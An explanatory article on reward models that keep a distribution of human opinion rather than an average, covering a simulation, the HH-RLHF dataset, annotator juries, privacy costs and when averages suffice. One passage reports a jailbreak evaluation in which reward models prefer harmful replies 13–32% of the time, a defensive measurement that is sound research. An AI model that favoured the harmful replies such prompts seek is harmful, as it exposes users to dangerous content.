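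A second version assigns a probability to each of a series of evenly spaced scores, so its distribution can have two peaks. If half of people love a reply and half hate it, as on item B, the model can put half the probability on a high score and half on a low one. Neither version separates disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, so a wide distribution doesn't prove that people fall into two opposing groups.

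The researchers first ran a simulation in which the options were numbers from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number, and a higher one was equally likely to be worth twice its number or nothing, so every option's average worth equalled its number. By Borda count, however, 0.7 wins 80% of comparisons and 0.9 only 50%, and ordinary training closely followed the Borda count. The new method correctly gave wide distributions to options above 0.8.

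They then used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. In half of its comparisons, people chose the more helpful and honest reply, and in the other half the less harmful one. The models weren't told which instruction applied, so the hidden difference was between two instructions rather than two groups of people. When trained on the helpfulness data alone, the bell-curve version attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the text. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data alone and 53% for both together. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the instructions.

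They tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. The "cautious" score is the first percentile of a reply's distribution instead of its mean.

| Reward model trained on both halves | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, mean score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
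| Evenly spaced scores, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both versions that stored a distribution did worse than the ordinary model until the researchers used the cautious score. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

### Costs and the choice of whose view to follow

The cautious score lets a small minority block a reply. That may be sensible for instructions on making a weapon, but it would rule out most statements about politics. Even with a distribution of opinion, a website must eventually delete a comment or keep it. Gordon and colleagues' program can at least show how much that decision depends on who is on the jury, by searching for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict.

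Fleisig and colleagues argue that the choice of whose judgements to use should depend on the task. Medical questions call for people with medical training, whereas all members of a community should have a say in its rules. Giving each user a personalised answer avoids a single verdict but could reinforce misinformation the user already believes.

Keeping the disagreement also makes it harder to check quality, because dissent no longer counts as a sign of carelessness. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that annotators contradict themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so a model that copies every reply will copy some noise. Fleisig and colleagues suggest including control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, and checking whether people give consistent answers. They also recommend limiting how many items one person can label, so a few prolific annotators don't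 dominate the dataset.

Modelling people individually requires a record of who gave each reply, and juries also require details such as race, gender or political affiliation. Each added detail reduces annotators' privacy. Small groups bear a particular burden, because researchers need many replies from few people, who may benefit little from the resulting system.

### When a plain average is enough

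An average is enough if the system's task depends only on the mean, as when it forecasts a random person's vote from averaged vote shares. An average is also a reasonable summary when the distribution of replies has a single peak, as in ProbCOPA, or when people differ mainly because of occasional mistakes.

When each item has only three to five replies and no record of who gave them, the average, perhaps with the standard deviation, is often a sensible training label. There is often too little information to model anything more detailed, since two replies near each end of the scale could reflect two groups with different views or just chance. Fleisig and colleagues still recommend releasing the individual replies where possible, because other researchers may need to combine them differently.
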